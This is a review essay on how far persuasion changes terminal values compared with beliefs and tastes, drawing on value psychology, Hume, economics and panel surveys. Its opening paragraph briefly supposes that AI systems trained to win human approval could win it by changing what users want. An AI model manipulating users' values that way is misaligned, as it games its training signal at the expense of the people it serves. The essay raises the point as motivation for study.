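# How far persuasion changes terminal values, compared with beliefs and tastes

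## What terminal values, beliefs and tastes are, and how a change in each is measured

Persuasion is influence through messages, rather than through force, payment or a change in someone's circumstances. For about a century, researchers have measured its effects on what people buy, what they think is true and which policies they support. There is much less evidence on whether messages can change what a person cares about for its own sake. This question matters for moral education, propaganda and recruitment to violent groups, and lately for AI systems trained to win human approval, because such a system could win approval by changing what users want.

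The definition of persuasion used here is close to the one in *Persuasion*, a review of the field by the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010). They include any message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, whether or not the message carries information, but exclude bribes and threats.

### Values, beliefs, attitudes and tastes

A terminal value is something a person cares about for its own sake, such as equality or security. An instrumental value is something she cares about because she thinks it serves a terminal value, which is how most people care about money. A belief is something she thinks is true about the world. An attitude is her favourable or unfavourable judgment of a particular object, person or policy, and it depends on both her beliefs and her values. A taste is a liking for particular things, such as a brand, a food or a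 kind of music, with no claim that others should share it.

Suppose a woman supports a cap on rents. Her support is an attitude. It may rest on a belief that the cap will keep poorer families in the city, and on a terminal value, equality. If someone convinces her that caps make landlords withdraw flats from the market, she may turn against the policy while caring about equality as much as before.

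Most psychological work on values goes back to the American psychologist Milton Rokeach. According to Steinert's *Psychology and Value* (2023), Rokeach defined a value in 1973 as an enduring belief that some "mode of conduct or end state of existence" is preferable to its opposite. Although he called a value a belief, it is a belief about what is preferable, and someone can hold it fixed while changing her mind about every matter of fact. Rokeach called end-states terminal values and ways of behaving, such as politeness and courage, instrumental values. This use of "instrumental" is narrower than the ordinary one. A person may care about honesty for its own sake, which makes it a terminal value in the sense defined above, but Rokeach would class it as instrumental. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory has largely replaced Rokeach's, found no support for treating ways of behaving as a separate class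 of values.

Philosophers use similar terms to make claims about what is good, whereas a terminal value in the psychological sense is a fact about a person, who can have a terminal value that is worthless or wicked. When philosophers call something finally valuable, they usually mean that it is worth having for its own sake. Many of them use "intrinsic value" for value that a thing has because of its own nature and not its relations to other things. Something can have final value without intrinsic value in this sense. For example, a museum might prize a pen for its own sake because it was used to sign a peace treaty, though the pen's worth comes entirely from that history. Steinert makes a similar distinction between "value", a quality of objects, and "values", the goals and ideals that people hold important.

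### How psychologists measure values

Rokeach gave people a list of 18 terminal values and a list of 18 instrumental values, and asked them to rank each list from most to least important. He assumed that everyone holds all 36 values and that people differ only in how they rank them. The ranking therefore measures value priorities, meaning how important each value is to a person relative to the others.

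Schwartz objected that Rokeach had chosen the items without a theory and missed some important ones, including tradition and power. His own theory starts from three needs that every society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival of groups. From these he derived ten basic values and arranged them in a circle with four regions, placing compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

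| Region of the circle | Basic values in it | Opposite region |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |

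Hedonism, the tenth value, sits between openness and self-enhancement. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz reports finding the same basic structure in samples from 67 countries. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values, which they tested on 6,059 people in ten countries. These narrower values can differ in what they predict. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society tended to expect harm from immigration, but how much they valued their personal security did not predict this.

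Several questionnaires measure values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate how important each of 56 items is as a guiding principle in their lives. In the simpler Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. Some people rate nearly everything as important, so Schwartz corrects each person's answers for their average rating. He argues that trade-offs between values guide action, and that only relative importance captures these trade-offs.

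When one value rises, its neighbours on the circle tend to rise with it and the values opposite tend to fall, according to the studies that Steinert reviews. Part of this pattern follows from how values are scored. In a ranking, one value can rise only if another falls, and scores centred on a person's own average behave in the same way. The scoring does not determine which values fall, however, so the concentration of losses on the opposite side of the circle supports the theory. Because both methods offset gains with losses, neither can detect that someone has come to care more about everything.

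A more serious limitation is that the questionnaires measure how important something is to respondents, but not whether they value it for its own sake. Two people may both rank security highest, one as an end in itself and the other because she thinks her children cannot flourish without it. A change in value priorities is therefore only indirect evidence of a change in terminal values. Some philosophers also argue that if an argument can make someone give up a value, it was never terminal.

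### Why a changed attitude does not reveal what changed

Many studies of persuasion measure only attitudes. A small model shows what this leaves out. Suppose a person's score for a policy is the weight she gives each of her values times the effect she believes the policy has on that value, summed over all her values. She cares about two values, equality (weight 0.6) and freedom (weight 0.4), and she believes the policy would help equality (+0.5) and hurt freedom (−0.5).

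| | Equality: weight × effect | Freedom: weight × effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 0.6 × (+0.5) | 0.4 × (−0.5) | +0.10 |
| Belief about freedom changes | 0.6 × (+0.5) | 0.4 × (−1.0) | −0.10 |
| Weights swap, beliefs stay | 0.4 × (+0.5) | 0.6 × (−0.5) | −0.10 |

She moves from mild support to mild opposition whether her belief about the policy changes or her weights swap, so a survey about that policy can't distinguish the two. Asking her about a second policy, which she believes would reduce equality by 0.5 and increase freedom by 0.5, can. Before any message, she scores the second policy at −0.10. If only her belief about the first policy has changed, that score stays at −0.10. If her weights have swapped, it rises to +0.10, even though no message mentioned the second policy.

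The same reading can also come from a third source, which political scientists call framing. For example, a speaker can describe a hate group's planned rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety without adding any fact. Druckman and Lupia's *Preference Change in Competitive Political Environments* describes framing as an effort to make citizens weigh one value more heavily than another. But a listener may give free speech more weight only while answering one question, without coming to care more about it in general.

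Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer value priorities from answers about particular issues. In one of his examples, a person who names protecting free speech as the country's most important goal is probably tolerant, but might instead belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Such answers also change with current events. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart classed people as "materialist" or "postmaterialist" by the national goals they chose from a list that included fighting rising prices. When other researchers replaced that option with creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. It was higher with the jobs option when unemployment was high, so the item partly measured the state of the economy.

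Purchases are also hard to interpret, because a rise in sales may reflect a new taste, a new belief, or simply a reminder that the product exists. In the 2009 working-paper version of their review, DellaVigna and Gentzkow divide theories of persuasion into belief-based ones, in which a message works by changing what the receiver thinks is true, and preference-based ones, in which it works in some other way. Even an advertisement with no factual content may work by changing a belief, since a shopper might take its expense as a sign of a good product.

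The direct remedy is to measure the parts separately. For the doctoral thesis *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change* (1972), which Rokeach supervised, Hollen asked students how far they agreed with a series of proposals, how they ranked 18 values, and how much they thought each proposal would help or hinder a given value. The last answer measures the believed effect in the model above. Few later studies have collected all three measures.

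### Three measures of effect

Researchers in different disciplines report the size of a persuasive effect in different units. Psychologists mostly use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the average person who received the message scored higher than about 58 per cent of those who did not. Marketing researchers use advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a one per cent change in advertising.

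Economists and political scientists often use the persuasion rate, the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those it reached who were not already doing as it asked. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

where y_T and y_C are the shares of the treated group and the control group who act as the message asks, e_T and e_C are the shares whom the message reached, and y_0 is the share who would have acted anyway. In their illustration, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point. If it reached only a tenth of the treated group, and 80 per cent would have voted regardless, the rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 per cent. The number needs careful handling. According to *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the formula as researchers commonly apply it often overstates the true share of people whom a message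 moved.

One trial shows why the three measures are hard to compare. A women's clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues over eight months and others 12. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the growth in purchases, the shares of customers who bought anything, and the persuasion rates. The elasticity and d below follow from those figures if the extra catalogues are counted as 42 per cent more advertising.

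| | Infrequent customers | Frequent customers |
|---|---|---|
| Share buying at least one item, 12 → 17 catalogues | 33.9% → 36.7% | 66.8% → 69.1% |
| Rise in number of purchases | 14% | 5% |
| Implied elasticity | about 0.34 | about 0.12 |
| Cohen's d for buying anything | about 0.06 | about 0.05 |
| Persuasion rate | 4.2% | 6.9% |

The catalogues worked almost three times as well on infrequent customers as on frequent ones when measured by elasticity. They worked better on frequent customers when measured by persuasion rate, because fewer of those customers were left to persuade. The two groups hardly differ when measured by d. None of these figures is wrong, but they measure different things, and an elasticity for yogurt can't be converted into a d for equality. Comparing how easily tastes and values change therefore requires looking at more than the headline number.

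### Size, duration, spread and behaviour

A large effect can be temporary. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between making a value more accessible, so that it comes readily to mind, and making it more important. A film may bring pleasure to mind for someone who normally gives it little weight, and if they fill in a questionnaire right afterwards, they will probably rate pleasure higher than they would have the day before. Researchers can tell a change in accessibility from a change in importance only by measuring again later. Of the 25 experiments on changing values that Russo and colleagues reviewed, only two, going by the review's descriptions of the designs, included a measurement weeks or months afterwards.

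The worked example suggests testing whether a change spreads to cases the persuader never mentioned. Early research found that some changes spread and others did not. Hollen describes American army studies from the 1940s in which films improved recruits' opinion of the Royal Air Force's part in the Battle of Britain without raising their general confidence in British fighting strength. In a 1956 study, by contrast, a message in favour of letting Black families move into white neighbourhoods also shifted attitudes on five related issues, including housing segregation of Mexicans and Jews. Spread alone does not prove that a value changed, because a broad new belief, such as that segregation damages a country's reputation, would affect attitudes on the same issues. The evidence for a value change is stronger when attitudes shift most on the policies that people think serve the value best, and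 when opposing values weaken.

Behaviour can also show whether values have changed. Schwartz lists voting, choice of occupation, religious observance and consumer purchases among the things that value priorities predict, so a real change in priorities should eventually appear in some of them. Giving up money or time is also stronger evidence than ticking a box. But an act, like an attitude, can have several causes, and a person whose values have changed may not have an occasion to show it for a long time. Behaviour is most informative when combined with evidence on duration and spread.

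### When people give the answer they think is wanted

The main threat to questionnaire evidence is that people who have just read an essay praising equality can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal what the researcher expects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies in which experimenters varied such cues. On average, the cues shifted answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21, on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d. In a new study, the shift would be expected to fall between 0.89 towards the hypothesis and 0.46 away from it, so the cues can hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

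More recent evidence is reassuring for online research. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues told some of their 2,254 participants what the study was meant to show. These participants took in the information, but it did not change how they divided money, judged a moral dilemma or rated a social group. None of the three tasks asked people to rank their values, so the result applies to value questionnaires only by analogy.

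Schwartz raises a related worry, that people may pay lip service to admirable values. He answers it with findings from Finland and Israel, where people inclined to present themselves in a good light did not report different values from anyone else. These findings are good evidence about surveys that compare one person with another, but weaker evidence about an experiment in which everyone in one group has just received the same hint. In such an experiment, the hint alone could produce an average shift of about 0.2 straight after the message.

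Experimenters can make it harder for participants to guess what response is expected by hiding the connection between parts of a study. In a 1966 study that Hollen describes, participants first learned which of several fictitious experts favoured teaching machines, and then read messages for or against the machines. A different experimenter ran the first part under a different pretext, and in later interviews the participants treated the two parts as unconnected. Measuring again some weeks later, in what looks like an unrelated survey, also hides the connection.

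## Theories of why values should resist persuasion or yield to it

Most theories on which terminal values resist persuasion start from the difference between ends and means. In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. He held that reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as arithmetic does, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the sum would not move him if he wanted nothing. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another matters to people only if they already care about one of the two. Hume also argued that only a contrary impulse can block an impulse, so reason, which cannot produce impulses, cannot block them either. And he thought a desire cannot be false because, unlike a belief, it does not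 represent anything.

On Hume's view, argument can undo a desire in only two ways. It can show that the thing wanted does not exist or lacks some quality, or that the chosen means will not achieve the end. If someone longs for a fruit because she expects it to taste excellent, and a friend convinces her that it does not, the longing stops. Argument cannot change ultimate ends. In the later *Concerning Moral Sentiment* (1751), Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. The chain of reasons has to end in something he wants for its own sake. Philosophers still dispute Hume's premise that belief alone cannot motivate, since some hold that believing an act to be wrong can by itself move a person not to do it.

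People can still be easy to persuade if Hume's argument is right. A few pages later in the *Treatise*, he advises anyone who wants to push a man to act to work on his violent passions rather than his reason. A listener may grant that something is valuable but feel little about it until an orator makes it vivid. Another person's bare opinion can have a similar effect, especially if he voices it with passion. Repetition can also create a new liking, even for something people first found harsh.

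### Whether only instrumental values change

Commenters on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, often defend the stronger claim that if an argument changes a value, the value must have been instrumental all along. They use "instrumental" in its ordinary sense, not Rokeach's, following Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). In one exchange, a commenter offered the counterexample of a priest who, after serving God for half his life, reads sceptical material online and loses his faith and, with it, many of his values. Another replied that serving God had only been the priest's way of being happy, helping people and understanding the universe.

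That may be true of this priest, but nobody asked him, while he still believed, whether he would go on serving God if it made him miserable and helped no one. If the only evidence that a value was instrumental is that an argument changed it, then the claim that arguments change only instrumental values is true by definition. It would hold whether a sceptic transformed how the priest spends his money and his Sundays or left him exactly as he was, so it can't be used to predict what persuasion can do to a person.

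The claim becomes testable once someone identifies terminal values in advance. A researcher could ask people whether they would still care about freedom if it made nobody happier or richer, then see whether arguments against freedom make those who say yes care less. Answers to the first question would be imperfect evidence, because people can call a value terminal to shield it from criticism and may come to believe that it is. One forum member had once felt that freedom was sacred, but came to value hierarchy and social order as well after hearing moral arguments. The member no longer thought that freedom had been a terminal value, but admitted that a brainwashed person would give the same account.

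### Fixed tastes and changing prices

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) gave a more elaborate version of this idea in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. Economists use "tastes" for preferences in general, so the proposal covers values as well as likings for food or music.

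In the model, households ultimately want "commodities", such as music appreciation, rather than the goods they buy. They produce these commodities from goods, time and skill. Listening to music builds skill, so each further hour yields more appreciation. Because appreciation then takes less time and fewer goods to produce, people consume more of it, though their taste for it has not changed. With heroin, by contrast, past use lowers the euphoria that a dose yields. If an addict's demand for euphoria falls only slightly when euphoria takes more heroin to produce, he takes more heroin while getting less euphoria.

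Advertising enters the model as information, true or false. Let x be the amount of a product that a household buys, p its price, and g(A) the amount of the commodity that the household thinks each unit yields after an amount A of advertising. Then

Z = g(A) × x, and the price of one unit of Z = p / g(A)

where Z is the amount of the commodity. Suppose a £100 necklace seems to a shopper to yield one unit of prestige, and after a campaign 1.25 units. The price of prestige has dropped from £100 to £80 a unit. She is now readier to buy the necklace, although she cares about prestige no more than before.

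Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis could not be proved directly, called it in one sense trivial, and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. It does better than the forum's claim because it yields predictions. For example, when conditions change permanently, older people should change their behaviour less than the young, since they have fewer years in which to recover the cost of learning new skills. But the same pattern would appear if older people's values had become more fixed, and nobody can observe how much prestige a household produces. A woman who once found string quartets dull and now loves them has changed in the ordinary sense, even if an economist describes her underlying preferences as constant.

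### Strong feelings with few arguments behind them

Psychologists who expect values to resist persuasion give a reason that can be tested. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change* (2011), treat values as central schemas, mental structures that people use to interpret events. These schemas are connected to people's goals, attitudes and self-image. People tend to remember events that fit such a schema and to forget or reinterpret those that do not. They should also defend their values more strongly than their attitudes, because values are closer to the self. The connections accumulate with age, which would make older people's values harder to change. If a central value does change, much of what is connected to it should change too.

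However, a value can be central without being well defended. Maio (2002), in *Values*, noted that people feel strongly about values such as freedom and use them as premises in debate, but that research had only recently begun to explore their rational foundations. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, had already proposed that values are truisms, beliefs that people widely share, rarely question and have few arguments for. On this view, someone who has never had to defend equality will have few replies ready when someone attacks it. In their experiments, asking people to analyse their reasons for a value changed the value, unless the experimenters had supplied supporting reasons. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that a message against equality had less effect on people who had first built a defence of equality.

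If people lack reasons for their values, as the hypothesis holds, drawing their attention to reasons should make them act on a value more than merely reminding them of it would. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) set out to test this prediction in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*.

Truisms would also look stable in ordinary life, because people have little reason to revise a value they seldom think about. Such a value could stay the same for decades and then change within hours if challenged. If so, stability in long-term surveys is weak evidence of resistance to persuasion, since the value may never have faced a serious challenge. The hypothesis is less plausible for contested values, such as religious tradition in a country divided over it, because most people there will have heard the opposing case and rehearsed an answer.

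### Two routes to a changed value

Bardi and Goodwin's model accounts for both resistance and yielding by giving value change two possible starting routes. On the automatic route, something in the surroundings brings a value to mind without the person noticing. They imagine a newcomer from a collectivist culture whose flatmate invites her to a spa. The invitation is in the local language, which she associates with individualism, so she thinks of pleasure rather than cost. She doesn't resist because she is unaware of being influenced. On the effortful route, something makes her consciously reconsider the value itself, and she may well resist. If a cue is strong or repeated, the process can move from the automatic route to the effortful one.

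By either route, they expect the change to be temporary, because the old schemas still shape how the person sees things. The change lasts if the same cue or challenge recurs and gradually strengthens the new schema. Occasionally a single challenge is enough, if it leads the person to think hard and relate the value to many parts of her life.

They name five things that can start the process:

- **Priming.** In an experiment they cite, American and Chinese participants did a task that made them think in terms of "I" or "we", and read a story about someone who put achievement or family first. Those in the "I" group then rated individualistic values higher, and those in the "we" group collectivistic ones.
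- **Adaptation.** A new job, country or baby alters which values a person can act on. People tend to downgrade values they cannot pursue and upgrade those that their surroundings reward. Security is an exception, because people who lack it want it more.
- **Identification.** Someone who joins a group and identifies with it picks up its way of interpreting events, and talk within the group may lead her to reconsider her own values. One study found such changes in new employees who spent time with mentors.
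- **Consistency maintenance.** People want their values to fit their picture of themselves. Rokeach used this by giving people an unflattering reading of their own value rankings, for instance that they were selfish. People may also infer their values from their conduct, so a new manager who gives orders every day may conclude that authority matters to her.
- **Direct persuasion.** Media messages and lessons work mainly by the effortful route and so provoke resistance. They should do best with values on which a person has no strong view, or which she already holds and the message can strengthen. They may also do better in hierarchical cultures, where people accept a school or employer as a legitimate source of values.

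Bardi and Goodwin believe that direct persuasion accounts for only a minority of value change. Adaptation to new circumstances can change values without any message, so if parenthood changes people's values, it does not follow that a speaker could have done the same. Messages can do more than persuade directly, though. They can also prime values, expose an inconsistency or invite someone into a group. Bardi and Goodwin's model counts any shift in a questionnaire rating as change, even one that soon fades. Russo and colleagues would attribute many such shifts to accessibility, or how easily a value comes to mind.

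### The argument that values must be malleable

In *Premise one*, part of a series of essays on AI and value change, Nora Ammann (2023) argues on philosophical grounds that values are malleable, and leaves the question of which changes are legitimate for later. She counts replacing a value, adding one and refining one as changes. For example, someone who has taken honesty to mean not saying false things refines that value when they decide it also rules out misleading people with true statements. She counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone another way, because otherwise the person would just be working out a value they had held all along.

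Ammann's main argument is that nobody is born with a representation of everything they will ever encounter. People therefore keep encountering situations they have no evaluative stance on, and forming one changes their values. She also cites childhood, when values are still unsettled. A child who hates all violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that peace depends on a state with a monopoly of force, and the early feeling does not determine which. Adults, too, are often unsure what they value, such as how much animals matter morally, and may resolve the doubt by extending a value they already hold. Ammann also draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who describes transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change people's values in ways they cannot foresee. Another philosopher she draws on, Agnes Callard, describes aspiration, in which someone works to acquire a value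 they only dimly grasp, as when they try to learn to enjoy haute cuisine.

Commenters reply that only instrumental values change in such cases. Preferences about how to organise society may shift, but they serve fixed terminal values, including standards for how the other preferences ought to change. Ammann had anticipated this objection with the case of Garry, who comes to love poetry. One could say that Garry has merely found a new way to get pleasure, but a deeper, fixed value can be posited behind any change, so the objection "explains too much". Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure does not help predict whether he will come to like jazz. One defender of fixed values also concedes that people are too incoherent to have them, which turns the thesis into advice about what people should try to preserve.

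Ammann's answer rebuts the definitional claim, but her positive case is weaker than it looks. People often judge new things by the values they already have. A voter who first hears of artificial wombs may ask what they would do for women's freedom, and form a new attitude without changing their terminal values. The child's two possible futures might differ only in a belief about whether states reduce violence. Paul's and Callard's cases are harder to explain without a change in terminal values, because the parent and the aspirant do not know beforehand what they will come to care about. But both cases depend on experience and effort, and a persuader may contribute little to either.

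### What each theory predicts

Few of these authors state their predictions in terms of size, duration, spread and behaviour, so most of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Theory | Size | Duration | Spread | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume on reason and passion | Small for argument about ends, larger for eloquence and custom | Eloquence fades, custom lasts | Argument alters only aims that rested on the corrected belief | Follows feeling, so a vivid appeal can work at once |
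| Only instrumental values change | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Stigler and Becker on stable tastes | Depends on the change in information, skill or price | As long as the information or skill lasts | Only to choices on which the information or skill bears | Changes while underlying preferences stay fixed |
| Values as central schemas | Smaller than for attitudes | Short | Wide, if the value moves at all | Returns to the old pattern |
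| Maio and Olson on truisms | Large for undefended values, small for defended ones | No clear prediction | To attitudes that rest on the value | Follows a value more closely when people have reasons for it |
| Bardi and Goodwin's two routes | Measurable after one cue or challenge | Short, unless repeated or thought through | Compatible values rise and opposing ones fall | Old pattern returns unless the change lasts |
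| Ammann on malleability | No prediction | Permanent after transformative experiences | Wherever the new value enters a person's reasoning | Must change if the value change is genuine |

The theories conflict most clearly over what happens when someone uses good arguments to attack a value that nearly everyone shares, such as equality. If centrality protects values, people's support for equality should weaken only a little, and less than their views on an ordinary policy question would. If values are truisms, that support should weaken a lot unless people have had a chance to prepare a defence.

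Researchers could use a different test to see whether a message changed only beliefs: wait until people's new priorities are stable, then retract the message's factual claims. If people accept the retraction and return to their earlier priorities, the message had changed only their beliefs, as Hume would expect of an argument. If they accept it but keep their new priorities, the changed beliefs can no longer be sustaining those priorities.

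## Long-term surveys of how values change in ordinary life

Values can change without anyone trying to change them, as people grow older, move abroad or live through a war. A study of persuasion therefore needs a baseline estimate of how much the same people would have changed without the message. The best estimates come from panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions again after months or years.

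Researchers look at changes in a group's average and changes in people's positions relative to one another. Rank-order stability measures how far people keep those positions. It is a correlation, equal to 1 if everyone keeps the same place and 0 if earlier scores don't help predict later ones. If a war made everyone value security more by the same amount, the average would rise but the rank order would stay the same.

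### Stability in adults

Schuster and colleagues, in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, reviewed 19 publications on 25 samples of adults who had answered questions about Schwartz's values at least twice. Rank-order stability was moderate to high, even among people going through potentially life-changing transitions. Average changes were small and rarely matched what theory or comparisons between age groups had predicted.

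Most studies of adults cover three years or less and use samples that were easy to recruit, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. One exception is *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), which followed 1,599 people in the Netherlands from 2008 to 2020. Participants rated Rokeach's 36 values seven times, and the researchers grouped the ratings into nine of Schwartz's ten values. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive rounds, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first round and the last.

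Noise in the answers explains much of why these correlations are low. The correlation was 0.53 after one year and fell only to 0.44 after 12 years. If people's values barely change in a single year, 0.53 is about the highest correlation these questions can produce, and the true stability over 12 years is roughly 0.44 / 0.53, or 0.83. The figure for the Dutch population may be lower, because only 24 per cent of the original panel answered every round, and they were older than the rest.

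Values can also be more stable among people who consider them important. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, asked 2,875 Australians to pick the most and least important values from sets of five, and repeated the exercise two years later. The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55 for values and 0.75 for personality traits. Among people who gave a value high importance, the average correlation for values was 0.77, about the same as for traits. For wealth, the correlation was 0.92 near the top of the importance range and 0.25 near the bottom. Benevolence and security did not follow this pattern.

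Lake and colleagues infer that people's most important values will also be the hardest to change deliberately. If so, an experiment that changes a value its participants care little about is weak evidence that a similar message could change their most important ones.

### Change in the young

*The development of social values in childhood and early adolescence* (Murcia-Álvarez, Tendais and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 papers on children aged 5 to 14, concluded that values become more stable with age. In middle to late adolescence, correlations over three years ranged from 0.30 for freedom of action to 0.56 for obeying rules, according to *Stability and change of basic personal values* (2025).

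People's values continue to change in their twenties. The Dutch Millennials in Leijen and colleagues' sample were 21 on average in 2008. Their rank-order stability over 12 years was 0.34, compared with 0.47 for baby boomers. Their average priorities also changed the most. At the start, they valued security much less and excitement much more than the generation born between 1925 and 1945. According to the fitted trends, about three-quarters of the security gap and two-thirds of the excitement gap had closed by 2020. These estimates are rough because the sample included only 106 Millennials.

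### Major events and the passage of time

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) pooled 35 studies that measured values at two points in time. It reports Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. A dash in the table means the paper gives no estimate, either because it was not significant or because there were too few studies.

| | Conservation | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Self-transcendence |
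|---|---|---|---|---|
| War and terrorist attacks | 0.94 | – | – | – |
| Economic upheaval | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Education | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Migration | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | – |
| Passage of time | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Deliberate interventions | – | – | 0.50 | 0.51 |

War and economic upheaval had the largest effects, in both cases on conservation values such as security and tradition. This fits Bardi and Goodwin's expectation that people who lack security come to want it more. But the estimate for war comes from only three samples, which mix children with adults, and the estimates for economic upheaval come from two.

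The table does not isolate the effects of the events themselves. In every region of Schwartz's circle, values changed with time alone about as much as they did with education, or more. A student who starts a degree at 18 is 21 when she finishes, so the difference between her values before and after includes changes that growing up would have brought anyway. Pop and David accept that time may explain part of the effect of education, migration and other drawn-out events.

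They also admitted studies that had no control group. Without similar people who did not migrate, for example, a researcher cannot separate the effect of migration from that of a recession in the same years. Even a comparison group may not be enough when people choose the event. In a study of English police trainees, people who already thought certain values important were more likely to develop them further, according to *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*

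Another difficulty is that all the estimates are positive, even though values on opposite sides of the circle usually move in opposite directions, as *The structure of intraindividual value change* confirmed in four long-term studies. Pop and David looked for change in general, without predicting a direction. If their method counted both rises and falls as positive, random fluctuations would have added to the totals instead of cancelling out. The estimate of about 0.5 for deliberate interventions has the same problem, so it does not show that interventions moved values by that much in the intended direction.

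### Lasting change and temporary fluctuation

When someone gives a different answer in a second survey, she may have changed her mind, or she may have misread the question or been in an unusual mood. A third survey helps to tell these apart. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the American General Social Survey, which between 2006 and 2014 interviewed three groups of adults three times each, at two-year intervals. If people change lastingly, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does. If they have a settled position and only fluctuate around it, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. The model is

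y₃ = α + β × [φ × y₂ + (1 − φ) × y₁]

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, α is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers together predict the last one, and φ is the weight on the more recent of them. A φ of 0.5 indicates settled positions, and a φ closer to 1 indicates lasting change.

One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have kept the new answer in the third interview. But 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, under 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The true number is probably about 37, which is still under 2 per cent, because the 129 already includes half of the people who changed for good. If 37 people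 changed for good and half of the other 220 happened to keep their new answer, the total is 147.

Kiley and Vaisey found no lasting change in people's answers to 40 per cent of 183 questions. On most questions, fewer than 1 per cent of people changed their answers lastingly, and the share never reached 5 per cent. Where age made a difference, younger adults usually changed more. For instance, there was no lasting change after the age of 30 in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative.

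The survey did not include a questionnaire on value priorities, but some of its questions are closer to values than others.

| Subject | Examples | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and social outlook | Gender roles, civil liberties | None on more than half of the questions |
| Policy | Government spending on particular areas | More than on most subjects, though answers were erratic |
| Beliefs about current conditions | Whether one could find a good job | Among the most |
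| Habits and affiliations | Churchgoing, party membership | More than for private attitudes |

Moral outlooks thus changed less than opinions on spending or beliefs about the job market. But this does not prove that persuasion changes values less than beliefs, because the job market changed during the Great Recession. Real events also affected the results for confidence in the executive branch. φ was 0.95 in the group whose first two interviews came before and after Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, but 0.57 in the group interviewed only under Obama. A fair comparison would need beliefs about facts that stayed the same, and the survey had few of those. Some questions close to values also showed lasting change, including whether children should obey or think for themselves.

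In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) applied a different statistical method to the same questions and tested each group of respondents separately. In 71 per cent of the 536 tests, settled positions explained the answers better than lasting change did. Lasting change was the better explanation in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive.

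Four years may be too short to catch slow change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used much longer panels and argued that adults keep changing. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lersch found lasting change on most questions, but it averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. When Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues analysed 609 questions from five countries, changes during the survey typically accounted for about 9 per cent of the lasting variation in answers. The rest came from differences that existed before the surveys began, including any that arose earlier in adulthood.

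A message that raised a value by 0.2 standard deviations and kept it there would match nearly three decades of ordinary change at Lersch's average rate. This comparison is rough because most of the questions were about attitudes rather than values.

We can learn less about tastes from these surveys. Kiley and Vaisey had no data on preferences for music genres or baby names, and the closest substitutes in their survey are habits. Vaisey and Kiley found lasting change in all three groups on only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home and went to bars. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that such changes last because something outside the person sustains them. Someone who starts going to a bar and makes friends there has a reason to return even if she never comes to like the place. Neither analysis tracked how much people liked particular brands or music, so we can't tell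 from them whether tastes are more or less stable than values.

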